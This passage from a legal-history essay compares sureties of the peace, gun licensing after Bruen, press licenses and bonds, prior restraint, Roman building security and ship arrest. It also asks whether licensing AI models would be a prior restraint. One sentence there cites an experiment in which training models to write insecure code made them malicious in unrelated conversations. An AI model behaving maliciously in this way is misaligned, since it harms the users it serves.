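Cornell has since developed his side of the argument. *The Long Arc of Arms Regulation in Public* (2022) follows English and American law "from surety to permitting" between 1328 and 1928, treating both as parts of one tradition. *The Right to Regulate Arms in the Era of the Fourteenth Amendment* finds that permit schemes based on good cause emerged after the Civil War. In it, Cornell argues that the Republicans who wrote the Fourteenth Amendment wanted to protect freed people's right of self-defense and to limit public carrying. *The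 Persistence of Common Law Limits on Armed Travel* (2025), his response to *Bruen*, accuses the Court and its defenders of applying "common law lite", by which he means a caricature of early American law that is wrong about how sureties worked.

A Texas law of 1871 offers some support for Cornell's idea that permits developed from sureties. It forbade carrying a pistol without reasonable grounds for fearing an unlawful attack, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld it twice. Under the Massachusetts statute, a person could cite a similar fear in answer to someone else's complaint. Texas made that fear a condition of carrying a pistol, and New York later made applicants prove something similar to an official in advance. Thomas conceded that the Texas cases supported New York but dismissed them as outliers. Cornell's idea is therefore plausible for the test of need, but the procedure changed completely,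 and the procedure matters more to someone who wants to carry a gun.

### What rare use implies

Thomas inferred from the lack of cases that the surety laws burdened hardly anyone. He was probably right about the population as a whole, since few people would have left a pistol at home to avoid a bond if almost nobody was asked for one. But the lack of cases doesn't show how heavy a bond was for the person who had to give it, and the Snowdens' experience suggests that the burden could fall on people with little money or standing.

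The same inference suggests that the bonds gave weak protection. As with any bond on complaint, a careless person has little reason to change when few people file complaints. People constantly complained about armed men, so it is hard to believe that bonds were rarely used because the threat of one kept dangerous men from arming themselves.

One cause of the weakness was that a complainant needed a reason to fear an assault before going to a magistrate. The *Detroit Free Press* called Michigan's surety law "absurd" for this reason in 1873. A complaint could work against a neighbor who had been making threats for weeks, but a man shot by a stranger in a sudden saloon quarrel had no such warning. Even a victim who had warning might be too afraid of revenge to complain, or might complain and fail, as the complainant against Bullock did.

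Legislators evidently wanted more than the bond, since none of the ten jurisdictions relied on it alone in the long run. Seven adopted their main restriction on carrying after the surety law, in some cases decades later. Virginia and Pennsylvania had begun to restrict concealed weapons beforehand, and the City of Washington banned all carrying in the same year that the District adopted its surety law. Most of the ten chose a criminal ban on concealed weapons, which police could enforce without waiting for a frightened person to complain.

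### Sureties as a reason to disarm people

Two years after *Bruen*, the surety laws became part of an argument for a modern gun ban. Federal law bars people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. Zackey Rahimi, a Texan under such an order, challenged the law, and a federal appeals court ruled for him in 2023. The court accepted that surety laws had a similar purpose, but it distinguished them because they let a person keep his weapons if he gave security, while the federal law took them away.

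The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Rahimi*, with Thomas as the only dissenter. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on both the surety laws and the old laws against going armed to terrify people. Under the surety laws, a magistrate could act against a dangerous person before he hurt anyone. Under the going-armed laws, offenders could lose their weapons and be imprisoned. Roberts concluded from the two together that the government may disarm someone who poses a clear threat of violence to another person.

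In *Bruen*, the Court said the record of surety-law enforcement was too thin to support a tradition of restricting public carry. In *Rahimi*, it used the same laws as evidence of a principle without showing that magistrates had enforced them often. The two uses are consistent, because disarming one person after a court has found him dangerous is closer to the surety procedure than refusing a license to everyone without a special need. But the surety laws alone cannot justify disarmament, because they let the accused keep his gun if he could post a bond.

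The Supreme Court limited the argument in *United States v. Hemani* in June 2026. The government had prosecuted Ali Hemani under a federal ban on gun possession by unlawful drug users, and compared the ban to old laws on habitual drunkards. The Court said these included laws that let judges demand surety bonds for drunkards' good behavior. It held that the comparison failed and that the prosecution could not stand. It reasoned that bonds for drunkards protected the community from scandal and did not normally require evidence that the person was violent.

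*Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026) criticizes this part of the decision, arguing that an ordinary person could have understood a bond for a drunkard as a precaution against future harm, much like a bond for someone who had made threats. Blackstone gives the Court some support, since he allowed bonds for good behavior on grounds of scandal alone. But the categories overlapped, and a magistrate who bound over a violent drunk may not have cared which purpose the bond served.

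The difference in procedure is clearer. According to FOX 4's *Supreme Court strikes down federal gun ban for unlawful drug users*, the older laws required a conviction or a hearing before a person lost any liberty, whereas the drug-user ban applied automatically. Rahimi lost his guns only after a court issued an order against him.

### Carry licensing in 2026

*Bruen* ended the "proper cause" test but not carry licensing. The Court left licensing based on objective criteria in place, though it warned that long waits or very high fees could make it unconstitutional. The federal suit over slow processing in Los Angeles relies on the same concern. New York replaced "proper cause" in July 2022 with a longer list of requirements, including 18 hours of training and proof of "good moral character". Officials there still exercise judgment about an applicant's character, but not about his need. A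 federal appeals court upheld the character requirement in 2024. More than half the states no longer require any license to carry a concealed handgun.

The Supreme Court's latest decision on carrying guns, *Wolford v. Lopez*, struck down a Hawaii rule that required license holders to get the owner's express permission before bringing a handgun onto private property open to the public, such as a shop. The Court decided the case by six votes to three on June 25, 2026, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down Hawaii law regulating firearms possession*. Mehta, in *Supreme Court Narrows Hawaii’s Private-Property Gun Ban*, names California, Maryland, New Jersey and New York as states with similar rules.

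The decision repeats the choice between permission and complaint on a small scale. Under Hawaii's rule, people needed a shopkeeper's permission to bring in guns, but now they can bring them in unless the shopkeeper tells them not to. Many owners will never think about the question, so the number of shops that admit guns depends on the default.

### Canada's peace bonds

Canada still uses an altered form of the surety of the peace, under section 810 of its Criminal Code. Somebody must actually fear injury to themselves, their partner or their child, or damage to their property, and a judge must find the fear reasonable. The police or another person may bring the complaint on the frightened person's behalf, which helps victims who are afraid to confront the defendant.

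A breach is punishable by up to four years in prison, so even a defendant with no savings has something to lose. But the state must prove the breach as a criminal offense, which is harder than collecting a debt.

In *R. v. Penunsi* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what may happen between the complaint and the hearing. A police officer feared that a man who was about to finish a prison sentence would commit a serious violent offense, and sought a related kind of peace bond against him under section 810.2. The man had not been charged with a new crime, and the Court had to decide whether the ordinary rules on arrest and bail applied to him.

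The court held that they did, with adjustments. A judge may have such a person arrested and may impose conditions before deciding whether the fear is reasonable. Because the person is not accused of an offense, the court told judges to interfere with liberty as little as possible and to resolve cases quickly. This interim power allows a judge to restrain a dangerous person before the hearing, but someone can also lose their liberty over an unfounded complaint that no judge has tested yet. Maine's statute creates a similar risk by providing for immediate arrest.

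Canadian prosecutors often drop a minor charge if the defendant agrees to a peace bond, a use that Blackstone did not describe. Because many peace bonds begin as ordinary prosecutions, the number of bonds is a poor measure of how often frightened people come forward on their own.

### San José's insurance mandate

San José, California, tried to make gun owners financially responsible without waiting for a complaint. A 2022 city ordinance requires residents who own guns to have homeowner's, renter's or gun liability insurance that covers accidental use. It exempts police officers, holders of concealed-carry licenses and people who cannot afford to comply. It also created an annual fee to fund programs to reduce gun harm.

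Gun-rights groups sued, and the city defended the insurance requirement by citing the nineteenth-century surety laws. Judge Beth Labson Freeman accepted the comparison when she refused to suspend the requirement in August 2022, and rejected the Second Amendment challenge the following year. Both the old laws and the ordinance imposed a financial obligation but let people keep their guns.

In May 2023 another federal judge, Renée Marie Bumb, took the opposite view and blocked New Jersey's requirement that people who carry handguns in public have at least $300,000 of liability insurance. She reasoned that the surety laws had applied only to people who had been reasonably accused, whereas New Jersey's mandate applied to everyone who carried.

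Bumb's distinction follows *Bruen* more closely, because an insurance mandate applies before anyone has shown cause for fear. San José's mandate also concerns accidents, while the surety of the peace was meant to prevent deliberate violence. Freeman's view is stronger on cost. Many homeowners already have a policy that covers gun accidents, so the mandate may cost them nothing, while a man facing a surety complaint in 1851 had to find people willing to risk their own money on his conduct.

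Those sureties had a reason to watch him. An insurer might offer a discount for a gun safe or refuse to cover a careless owner, but the ordinance doesn't require either.

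## Licenses, sureties and deposits for the press

Governments have used both licenses and bonds to control printing. The press is a good place to look for chilling effects because librarians have cataloged much of what printers published, so historians can compare output before and after a rule changed. By contrast, nobody can count the people who left a pistol at home to avoid a surety.

### English licensing, 1662 to 1695

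British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* gives the full text of England's 1662 licensing law. With few exceptions, nobody could print a book until a licenser had approved it. The Lord Chancellor and senior judges approved law books, the Secretaries of State approved books on history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London approved most of the rest. The licenser kept a manuscript so that the printer could not alter the text later. He also certified that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners. The Act set no deadline for his decision and provided no appeal.

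Parliament also limited the number of master printers, planning to let it fall to twenty, not counting those who worked for the king and the universities. Anyone allowed to have a press had to give a £300 bond, with sureties, not to print unlicensed books, so this discretionary license came with a universal bond. Royal messengers and the heads of the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, could search for unlicensed printing. A printer who broke the Act was barred from the trade for three years, and for life if he did it again.

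The Licensing Act was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, according to Deazley (2008) in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*. By the 1690s it had many critics, whose arguments Robertson (2020) collected in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*. An anonymous petitioner in 1693 put the cost of licensing at £20 to £40 a year for each bookseller or printer. George Ridpath, owner of the newspaper *Flying Post*, argued in 1696 that a book could lose its market while the licenser read it, so booksellers made up the loss by printing works that no licenser would approve, which sold better. If he was right, licensing encouraged some of the publications it was meant to stop.

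Historians disagree about why the House of Commons let the Act lapse in May 1695. Deazley thinks the reasons were mainly commercial, since members complained at length about the Stationers' monopoly and the high price of classical authors. Robertson gives more weight to principle. The philosopher John Locke had circulated a memorandum in which he argued that the Act's terms were so broad that officials could approve only what suited them. The Commons similarly objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the term. The two explanations are compatible, because the Act protected the Stationers' business and relied on them to help enforce its rules.

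### Print after the license

British printers and their competitors abroad produced an average of 1,749 titles a year from 1691 to 1694 and 3,001 in 1715, an increase of 72%, by Robertson's count from a catalog of early books in English. Output in the early 1690s was already higher than in 1670, 1675, 1686 and 1687, when the totals were all below 1,500. Newspapers grew faster than books. The *Post Boy* and the *Flying Post* both began in 1695, according to Gale, a publisher of historical archives. England had no provincial newspapers before that year and more than twenty by the early 1720s. The number of newspaper copies printed annually rose from under one million in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*.

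The end of licensing did not cause all of this growth. Religious toleration and the end of the Stationers' monopoly also helped printers, and a 1694 law requiring more frequent elections gave pamphleteers more to argue about. After Parliament allowed longer gaps between elections in 1716, output fell to 2,112 titles by 1718. That was still 21% above the average for the last years of licensing, and Robertson found that output stayed well above its earlier level through the 1720s and 1730s.

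A few authors left direct evidence of a chilling effect. William Denton wrote in 1689 that he had hidden a treatise for several years because the government "would not bear such Prints". The licensing law was still in force when he published the treatise, but the Revolution of 1688 had replaced James II and his officials. Authors' willingness to print under a discretionary license depended partly on who held office.

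After 1695, writers could still go to prison for seditious or blasphemous libel, and in 1720 the government executed a nineteen-year-old apprentice, John Matthews, for printing a pamphlet in support of the exiled Stuarts. But enforcement had become harder. Weeks after the Act lapsed, the government's lawyers advised that officials could no longer search houses for presses on a general warrant and needed specific information, given on oath.

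Several people proposed milder licenses. In 1700 Lewis Maidwell suggested a register of every publication, kept by an official who would record the title but not read the text. That would have been close to an objective license. Around 1712 another writer proposed reviving the 1662 Act without fees and with a limit on how long a licenser could keep a manuscript. Parliament adopted neither plan.

### Blackstone's rule

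In the same volume where he described sureties of the peace, Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications". By this definition, the Act of 1662 violated the liberty of the press, but the government could still punish a writer for libel after publication.

A bond is harder to classify. No official reads the text in advance, but a printer who must pledge money before publishing risks more with every doubtful sentence, and a printer who cannot find sureties may not publish at all.

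### Bonds on complaint in Pennsylvania

In 1797 the chief justice of Pennsylvania required William Cobbett, an English journalist in Philadelphia charged with being a common libeler, to give a bond for good behavior with two sureties. The state later sued to collect on the bond, alleging that he had kept publishing libels (*Respublica v. Cobbett*, Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1798).

*Respublica v. Cobbet* (1800) went before a jury in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. Chief Justice Edward Shippen told the jurors that a libel broke such a bond and that they could decide whether Cobbett's writings were libels. The state did not have to convict him of a crime first. The jury found for the state. Shippen did not give the sum in his charge, but he admitted that letting a single justice set any figure he liked might lead to oppression. He also worried that sureties could lose their money at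 a trial held after the writer had left and could not defend himself. The bond evidently had not silenced Cobbett, since the state's case was that he had kept publishing.

Shippen had told a jury that the judges could reduce a forfeiture on these bonds. Four years later, in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Davies* (1804), he conceded that the statute gave them no such power. One libel in a newspaper forfeited the whole sum, and only the executive could forgive it. He repeated an argument from the trial that every justice of the peace could therefore "indirectly put a restraint upon the press".

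The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania then limited the practice in *Commonwealth v. Duane* (1807). The Marquis de Casa Yrujo, Spain's envoy to the United States, had complained of two libels in the *Aurora*, a Philadelphia newspaper edited by William Duane. Duane offered a bond to appear for trial but refused one for good behavior, and the mayor jailed him. Chief Justice William Tilghman released him once he gave the bond to appear.

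Tilghman did not think the state constitution prohibited bonds for good behavior in libel cases. He reasoned that a man under bond could still publish what he pleased, and would lose nothing if he published nothing unlawful. But he saw the same dangers as Shippen, and added that an editor could forfeit the money without a grand jury considering the charge. A bond for good behavior, unlike a surety of the peace, was at the judge's discretion, and it was easier to forfeit. Tilghman therefore advised that judges should generally not demand one for libel before conviction.

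His distinction is sensible. A person bound to keep the peace knows fairly well what an assault is, but an editor often cannot know whether a jury will call an article a libel, so he has to avoid lawful criticism too if he wants to be sure of keeping his money.

### Universal bonds in Britain and France

Britain imposed a universal bond on newspapers in December 1819, four months after cavalry killed protesters at a reform meeting in Manchester. The statute, *An Act to subject certain Publications to the Duties of Stamps*, covered newspapers and short or cheap pamphlets on public affairs. Publishers within twenty miles of London had to give a bond of £300, and publishers elsewhere £200. Two or three sureties together had to pledge an equal sum. The bonds guaranteed payment of any fine for blasphemous or seditious libel. Each publication without a bond carried a £20 penalty, so fifteen unbonded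 issues could cost a London publisher £300, the amount of his bond.

Publishers needed sureties with money, but did not have to deposit cash. A surety could withdraw on twenty days' notice, and the publisher then had to stop publishing until he found another. A nervous surety therefore had some of the power of a licenser, without having to give reasons or face an appeal.

A speaker in UK Parliament's *HC Deb 15 December 1819 vol 41 cc1175-8* said the main aim was to put responsibility on people who published such works. Opponents replied a week later in UK Parliament's *HC Deb 22 December 1819 vol 41 cc1459-515*. Ralph Bernal said newspaper sellers and owners from several parts of the country had told him that men with little capital could not find the sureties. George Lamb quoted Blackstone and called the bond a censorship of writers below "a certain fortune", whatever their principles.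 A rich man could publish a libel and sacrifice a few hundred pounds, while a poor man with talent would have to ask a friend to risk money on an offense that nobody could define. John Calcraft contrasted the sum with the £10 that publicans pledged to keep order in their houses.

Cooper, a supporter of the bill, answered that it merely made publishers give security to "abide the award of a judge and jury". That fairly describes a bond for someone who can get one, but it does not answer Lamb's complaint about people who could not get one.

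The opponents' speeches were predictions and do not show how many papers closed. The bond's effect is also hard to separate from that of the newspaper tax, which the same Act extended to cheap pamphlets. England had more than 70 provincial newspapers in 1800 and 130 in 1832, so the bond did not stop the press as a whole from growing. But the government was targeting cheap political papers, and the total could have hidden closures among them because it also included prosperous local papers. Parliament repealed the Act in 1869.

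French governments required a deposit called the *cautionnement*, from which the state could collect a newspaper's fines. This was harder on a poor publisher than the British bond because he had to hand over the money at the start. A law of September 1835 set the deposit for a Paris daily at 100,000 francs, which nobody without wealthy backers could afford. Under the law of July 1850, reproduced on the French history site 1851.fr (2020), a manager who failed to hand in a receipt for payment on time had to stop publishing. Fines for repeated press offenses also accumulated instead of merging into one.

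At least one paper closed because of the deposit. When the government revived the requirement in the summer of 1848, the priest Félicité de Lamennais shut *Le Peuple constituant* and ended its last issue with the words "Silence au pauvre!" (silence to the poor). There is indirect evidence that the deposit kept other papers from starting. According to Université Paris 1, the number of French newspapers rose sharply during the revolutions of 1830, 1848 and 1870, when controls tended to collapse. But revolutions also create news and readers, and the press grew under the deposit too, with about forty times as many copies in 1870 as in 1812. BnF, the French national library, likewise describes a press that was modernizing in the 1830s while it still had to post deposits. France abolished the system in 1881.

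In Pennsylvania, only editors whom somebody had accused had to give bonds, so a powerful complainant such as Yrujo could trouble a particular critic. A universal bond cannot single out a critic in this way, but it stops poor people from founding newspapers, and a newspaper that was never founded leaves no court record like the one from Duane's case. British publishers could face both kinds of bond, because the Act of 1819 also let judges require good behavior as a condition of bail from anyone charged with libel.

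### Prior restraint in American law

American lawyers call a legal bar on speech before publication a prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a version of Blackstone's rule to the states. A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters, and a judge barred its publishers from producing such a paper again. The Court struck down the law 5–4.

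The proceedings in *Near* began with a complaint about issues already in print, and no licenser had read them before publication. The Court still found a prior restraint, because the order covered future issues and the publishers would have had to satisfy a judge to keep publishing. A restriction on speech can therefore be unconstitutional even if it begins with a complaint.

The government can rarely justify a prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, summarize the main cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The test they draw from that case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped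 the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Courts have been more tolerant of licenses. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction but allowed states to license films under certain conditions. The censor has to prove that the film is unlawful. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the license or go to court, and the court must rule promptly.

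| Part | English book license, 1662 | Maryland film license before *Freedman* | Film license after *Freedman* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The author or printer | The exhibitor, once the censor refused | The censor |
| Who must go to court | Nobody, since there was no appeal | The exhibitor | The censor |
| What happens if the decision is slow | The book stays unpublished | The film stays banned during the appeal | The law limits the delay |

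Under the Act of 1662, a licenser could suppress a book by never ruling on it. *Freedman* removes that option. A censor can still refuse a film, but he must be prepared to defend the refusal in front of a judge, which makes refusing more work than approving. These safeguards apply to licenses that depend on what someone wants to say. According to Mark and Scher, a permit that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech does not need them.

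### Would a license for AI models be a prior restraint?

Mark and Scher asked how American courts would treat a law requiring developers to get government approval before training an AI model, releasing it for download or offering access to it online. Both want the government to restrict dangerous models. They analyzed a hypothetical scheme, since they wrote nine months before the US government's June 2026 order against the AI company Anthropic.

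They concluded that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read and discuss them. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a federal court in the 1990s treated an academic's encryption program as speech. They think the amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the trillions of numbers that training produces. Weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person, so they resemble the machine-readable code that the appeals court in *Bernstein* declined to protect. The amendment probably protects a model's outputs as the user's speech, but the model has no right to speak.

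If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval requirement as an administrative prior restraint, like Maryland's film license. It could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government bore the burden of proof. They consider a ban on publishing AI research much harder to defend, because it would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

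The legal standard then depends on whether a safety test regulates content. A rule that applies regardless of the content of a model's output needs only a substantial connection to an important public interest, and Mark and Scher think AI safety would easily qualify. They accept that testing whether a model gives instructions for making biological weapons would probably regulate content. The government would then have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without having to prove that an attack was imminent.

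The strongest contrary view is that a license for a language model is a license for speech. The model produces text, and an official who refuses approval because of that text decides what the public may read. Training a model to pass a test can also change what it says about other subjects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code made them malicious in unrelated conversations, and research suggesting that safety training can worsen political bias. A model's text may be protected even though it has no human author. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that the First Amendment covers the words of foreign propagandists and dead people, because listeners have rights too.

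Mark and Scher reply that safety tests are aimed at dangerous conduct, and that judges have often upheld controls on software because of what it does. In one case, a court allowed the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. This is a good answer for a test limited to weapons, but a much weaker one for a license that an official could refuse on a general judgment of safety. That standard would be about as vague as the 1662 ban on "offensive" books.

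The argument that model weights are not speech is also weaker than it seems. A printing press is not speech either, but Parliament limited the number of presses to control what people could print. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. If a model's outputs are its users' speech, a court could treat a ban on releasing the weights the same way.

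The *Freedman* safeguards would be hard to apply to AI even if a court accepted the license. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing a model may take much longer, and Mark and Scher fear that government procedure is too slow for the technology. They also want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to justify a refusal. A statute could try to satisfy both demands by requiring the developer to hand over its test results and giving the agency a fixed number of weeks to approve the model or prove in court that it is dangerous.

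## Security on demand for Roman buildings and for ships

In Roman property law and the modern law of ship arrest, a complaint almost automatically leads to a demand for security, and an owner who refuses can lose the house or the ship. By contrast, magistrates rarely demanded a bond for carrying a pistol, and American judges came to distrust bonds for printing.

### The neighbor's ruinous house

A Roman whose neighbor's house collapsed onto his own might have no claim for the damage unless he had obtained security beforehand. The jurist Gaius explained this rule in the *Digest*, a collection of legal writings issued by the emperor Justinian in 533 and reproduced in English by Université Grenoble Alpes. Many jurists thought the neighbor did not even have to clear away the rubble if he was willing to abandon it.

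The remedy was the *cautio damni infecti*, or security against damage not yet done. Sitek's *Damnum futurum (damnum infectum)* describes such damage as a realistic threat. The worried neighbor went to the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, and swore that he was not acting merely to annoy. The owner then had to promise to pay for any damage that defects in the house caused within a period the praetor set. The owner's promise was enough, but someone who only had the use of the house had to provide sureties.

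If the owner refused, the praetor let the neighbor take possession of the dangerous part of the building, or all of it if the parts were closely joined. If the owner still offered no security after some time, a second decree let the neighbor begin acquiring ownership, and the owner could no longer get the house back by offering security. Local magistrates also had a reason to act, because one who neglected to require security could be liable to the complainant for the resulting loss.

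If the wind blew tiles onto the house next door, an owner who had given the promise paid only if his roof was weak, not if the storm would have wrecked even a sound building. The neighbor could recover the cost of propping up his own house and the rent he lost when tenants moved out because they were reasonably afraid. But he could not recover the full cost of expensive wall paintings.

The jurist Africanus discussed a man who asked his neighbor for security, was refused, and had not yet gone to the praetor when the house fell. He bore the loss because he had started too late. Unlike a damages suit, this rule gave people a strong reason to complain early.

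An owner who refused to give security could lose the house, so the threat worked even if he had no cash. The threat was weaker if the house was worth less than the repairs, because the owner might prefer to give it up. But the neighbor could then repair or demolish the house himself.

### Objections to new construction

Romans had a faster procedure, the *operis novi nuntiatio*, for work that had just begun. An objector could give notice at the site to anyone working there, even a slave, without a magistrate's permission, and the builder had to stop. A builder who carried on had to demolish whatever he added, even if he had the right to build it.

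The builder could resume work by giving security that he would restore the site if he lost the case. The praetor then forbade the objector to obstruct him by force, whichever of them was right about the law. The jurist Ulpian thought this served both sides, since the objector had his security and the building was not left half-finished. Work that was dangerous to delay, such as repairing a sewer, did not have to stop.

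Church law later gave the objector more time. In the thirteenth century, Pope Gregorius IX, in *Decretalium compilatio*, made the builder wait three months for the objector to prove his case, even if the builder offered security. Under the earlier rule, offering security could have let him resume work within a day.

The Italian Civil Code has versions of both Roman procedures. Under Article 1171, according to Consulenza Legale Italia's *La denuncia di nuova opera*, an owner or possessor who fears damage from new construction may complain to a judge before the work is finished and within a year of its start. The judge can stop the work or let it continue, and can order security in either case. Article 1172 covers an existing building, tree or other object that threatens serious and imminent damage. The Italian builder is better protected than the Roman one, because he can keep working until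 a judge has considered the complaint.

### How a ship arrest works

Shipowners do not have to post security for ordinary commercial claims before they trade. But a foreign owner may have nothing within a creditor's reach except a ship that will sail in a day or two. The creditor can therefore ask a court in the port to arrest the ship, which means detaining it as security for the claim.

*Stallion Eight Shipping Co. S.A. v NatWest Markets PLC* (Etherton, Gross and Flaux, 2018), a decision of the English Court of Appeal, describes the procedure for arresting a ship in England. The claimant files a declaration that identifies the ship, outlines the claim and gives the amount of security sought. The claimant also promises to pay the expenses of the Admiralty Marshal, who carries out arrests. If the papers are in order, the court must issue a warrant, and no judge considers whether the claim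 is likely to succeed. The marshal then detains the ship until the owner or its insurer provides security. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship. A court or an arbitrator decides the claim later, and any award is paid from the security.

The security is usually a letter of undertaking, a written promise to pay, from the owner's protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liabilities. Clubs often send the letter as soon as a claimant threatens to arrest the ship. Teare (2018), in *Natwest Markets Plc v Stallion Eight Shipping Co. SA*, the judgment under appeal, counted 165 admiralty claims in England in 2017 but only 10 arrests and 3 sales.

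Two treaties set common rules for arresting ships. The Irish Oireachtas' *Jurisdiction of Courts (Maritime Conventions) Act, 1989* (1989) reprints the first, from 1952, and Likumi.lv's *International Convention on Arrest of Ships, 1999* (1999) contains the second. Britain applies the 1952 treaty but has not ratified the 1999 one, which only 11 countries had ratified by 2018.

| Rule | 1952 convention | 1999 convention | English practice |
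|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the owner's security | A sufficient sum, which the court sets if the parties disagree | The same, but no more than the ship's value | The claimant's best reasonably arguable case, plus interest and costs |
| Counter-security from the claimant | No provision | The court may require it | Not normally required |
| Claimant's liability for an unjustified arrest | Left to the law of the country of arrest | Left to the law of the country of arrest | Only for bad faith or gross negligence |

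Both conventions generally prevent a claimant from arresting the ship again over the same claim once the owner has given adequate security.

### The arrest of the *Alkyon*

The English case began with a loan of $15.7 million to a company whose only asset was a ship, the *Alkyon*. In March 2018 the bank valued the ship at $15.25 million, or 112% of the outstanding debt. The contract required 125%, so the bank asked for another $1.75 million of security. The owner disputed the valuation. The bank called in the whole loan, claimed about $13.5 million, and had the ship arrested when it reached the Tyne on June 26.

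The owner said that each day of detention cost it $11,350 in hire, of which $3,500 to $4,000 would have been profit. Many of a ship's expenses continue while it is under arrest, so the real loss was probably nearer the full hire. Thirty days would cost $340,500 in hire. If the arrest lasted until the Court of Appeal ruled in December, 168 days later, the total would be about $1.9 million.

Suppose interest and legal costs added $2 million to the bank's claim. The owner would have to provide $15.5 million to free the ship in England, or $15.25 million under the 1999 convention if the court accepted the bank's valuation. If a guarantor charged 1% a year, the English security would cost $155,000 a year, about two weeks' hire, so an owner who can get a guarantee on these terms has good reason to take it.

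This owner said it could not get one. P&I clubs do not insure disputes over loans, and the company had already mortgaged its only ship to the bank. Its director believed the bank was using the arrest to force a sale. The judges were not convinced, because the owner had not shown that its shareholders were unable to help. If the judges had considered only the company's own resources, owners could have avoided giving security by putting each ship in a separate company with no other assets.

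An insured claim is much less disruptive. If the *Alkyon* had faced a $2 million claim for damaged cargo and its club had sent a letter within two days, the owner would have lost $22,700 in hire, about 1% of the claim.

### Who pays for an unjustified arrest

The *Alkyon*'s owner asked the court to release the ship unless the bank promised to pay for the detention if its claim failed, but the court refused. Such a promise serves a similar purpose to counter-security but is weaker, since the claimant does not have to set any money aside.

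Etherton and colleagues acknowledged that the English rule can be harsh. It dates from 1858, when a claimant had to arrest a ship to begin a case, a requirement that ended in the late nineteenth century. Someone who asks an English court to freeze a defendant's bank accounts must normally promise to cover any loss this causes. Sir Bernard Eder, a former judge, had argued for more than twenty years that people who arrest ships should make the same promise.

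The best argument on the other side concerns small claimants. A sailor owed $20,000 in wages could not cover $340,500 of lost hire, 17 times his claim, so he would probably give up even if he was certain to win. The law professor Martin Davies warned that only the largest or most obvious claims would survive. Teare also feared that insurers would be slower to send letters if they thought a claimant might not be able to afford to keep the ship under arrest.

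That second fear is more speculative, because some other countries do demand counter-security. In a 2018 survey of 38 national maritime law associations, 11 said their courts required it, 13 said they did not, and 13 said it was up to the judge. A comment on the draft of the 1999 convention, published by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, supported counter-security because it makes claimants reconsider arrests that are doubtful or meant to apply unreasonable pressure, but noted that cargo owners might object.

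Italy's Constitutional Court considered the same problem in *Sentenza 113/1963* (1963). Ida Piccinelli had complained about Guido Tommasoni's construction work in Avezzano. The local judge inspected the site, heard both of them and stopped the work. Tommasoni then asked that Piccinelli give security, but the judge doubted that the constitution allowed this, given her right to go to court. The Constitutional Court held that it did, reasoning that people can use complaints about new construction to wear down or even blackmail an opponent.

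But the court also set limits. A judge should look at the case at least briefly before security is demanded, and the demand should not depend on the complainant's personal or social position. The security must not be so heavy that going to court becomes practically impossible. Under Article 1171, the security covers the loss that stopping the work would cause, so a trivial complaint about a large project can require a large pledge. The 1999 convention lets a court choose the sum and reduce it later.

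Letting a judge decide whether to require counter-security, as the convention does, seems better than always or never requiring it. A judge can ask a bank for security covering the full cost of detention and a sailor for little or nothing. This discretion creates some uncertainty for both sides, which an English claimant entitled to a warrant as of right does not face.

### Harm that has not happened

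Ship arrest works well because most disputes are about money the claimant says is already due. The claimant knows who owes it and has a good reason to pursue it. The ship is in port, and an insurer is usually ready to promise the sum. A court can act within days because it can detain the ship before deciding who is right.

The procedure can still work when the harm is only feared. Roman neighbors could see a leaning wall and knew whose house it would hit, and the likely loss was limited to roughly the value of that house and its contents. Most of these advantages disappear if the harm would fall on the general public.

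The amount of security is much harder to set for a feared disaster than for an unpaid fuel bill, where the claimant's best arguable case is the invoice plus interest. For a disaster, that case is the worst accident an expert can plausibly describe, and the owner may find nobody willing to guarantee that much. The 1999 convention makes the security affordable by limiting it to the ship's value, but security for a $15 million ship would cover only 3% of the harm from a $500 million oil spill.

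Insurers are also less likely to provide security against an unprecedented danger, such as one from a new AI model, because they have little to base a price on. P&I clubs, by contrast, have long experience of collisions and damaged cargo. Without an insurer, a complaint meant to produce security may stop the activity instead.

A judge who must forecast a disaster also needs evidence from both sides, which takes longer than checking a claimant's papers. The law therefore needs a rule on whether the activity may continue in the meantime. An arrested ship has to stay in port and a Roman builder had to stop work, but in both cases the owner could end the delay by giving security, which is impossible while the parties are still arguing about the amount.

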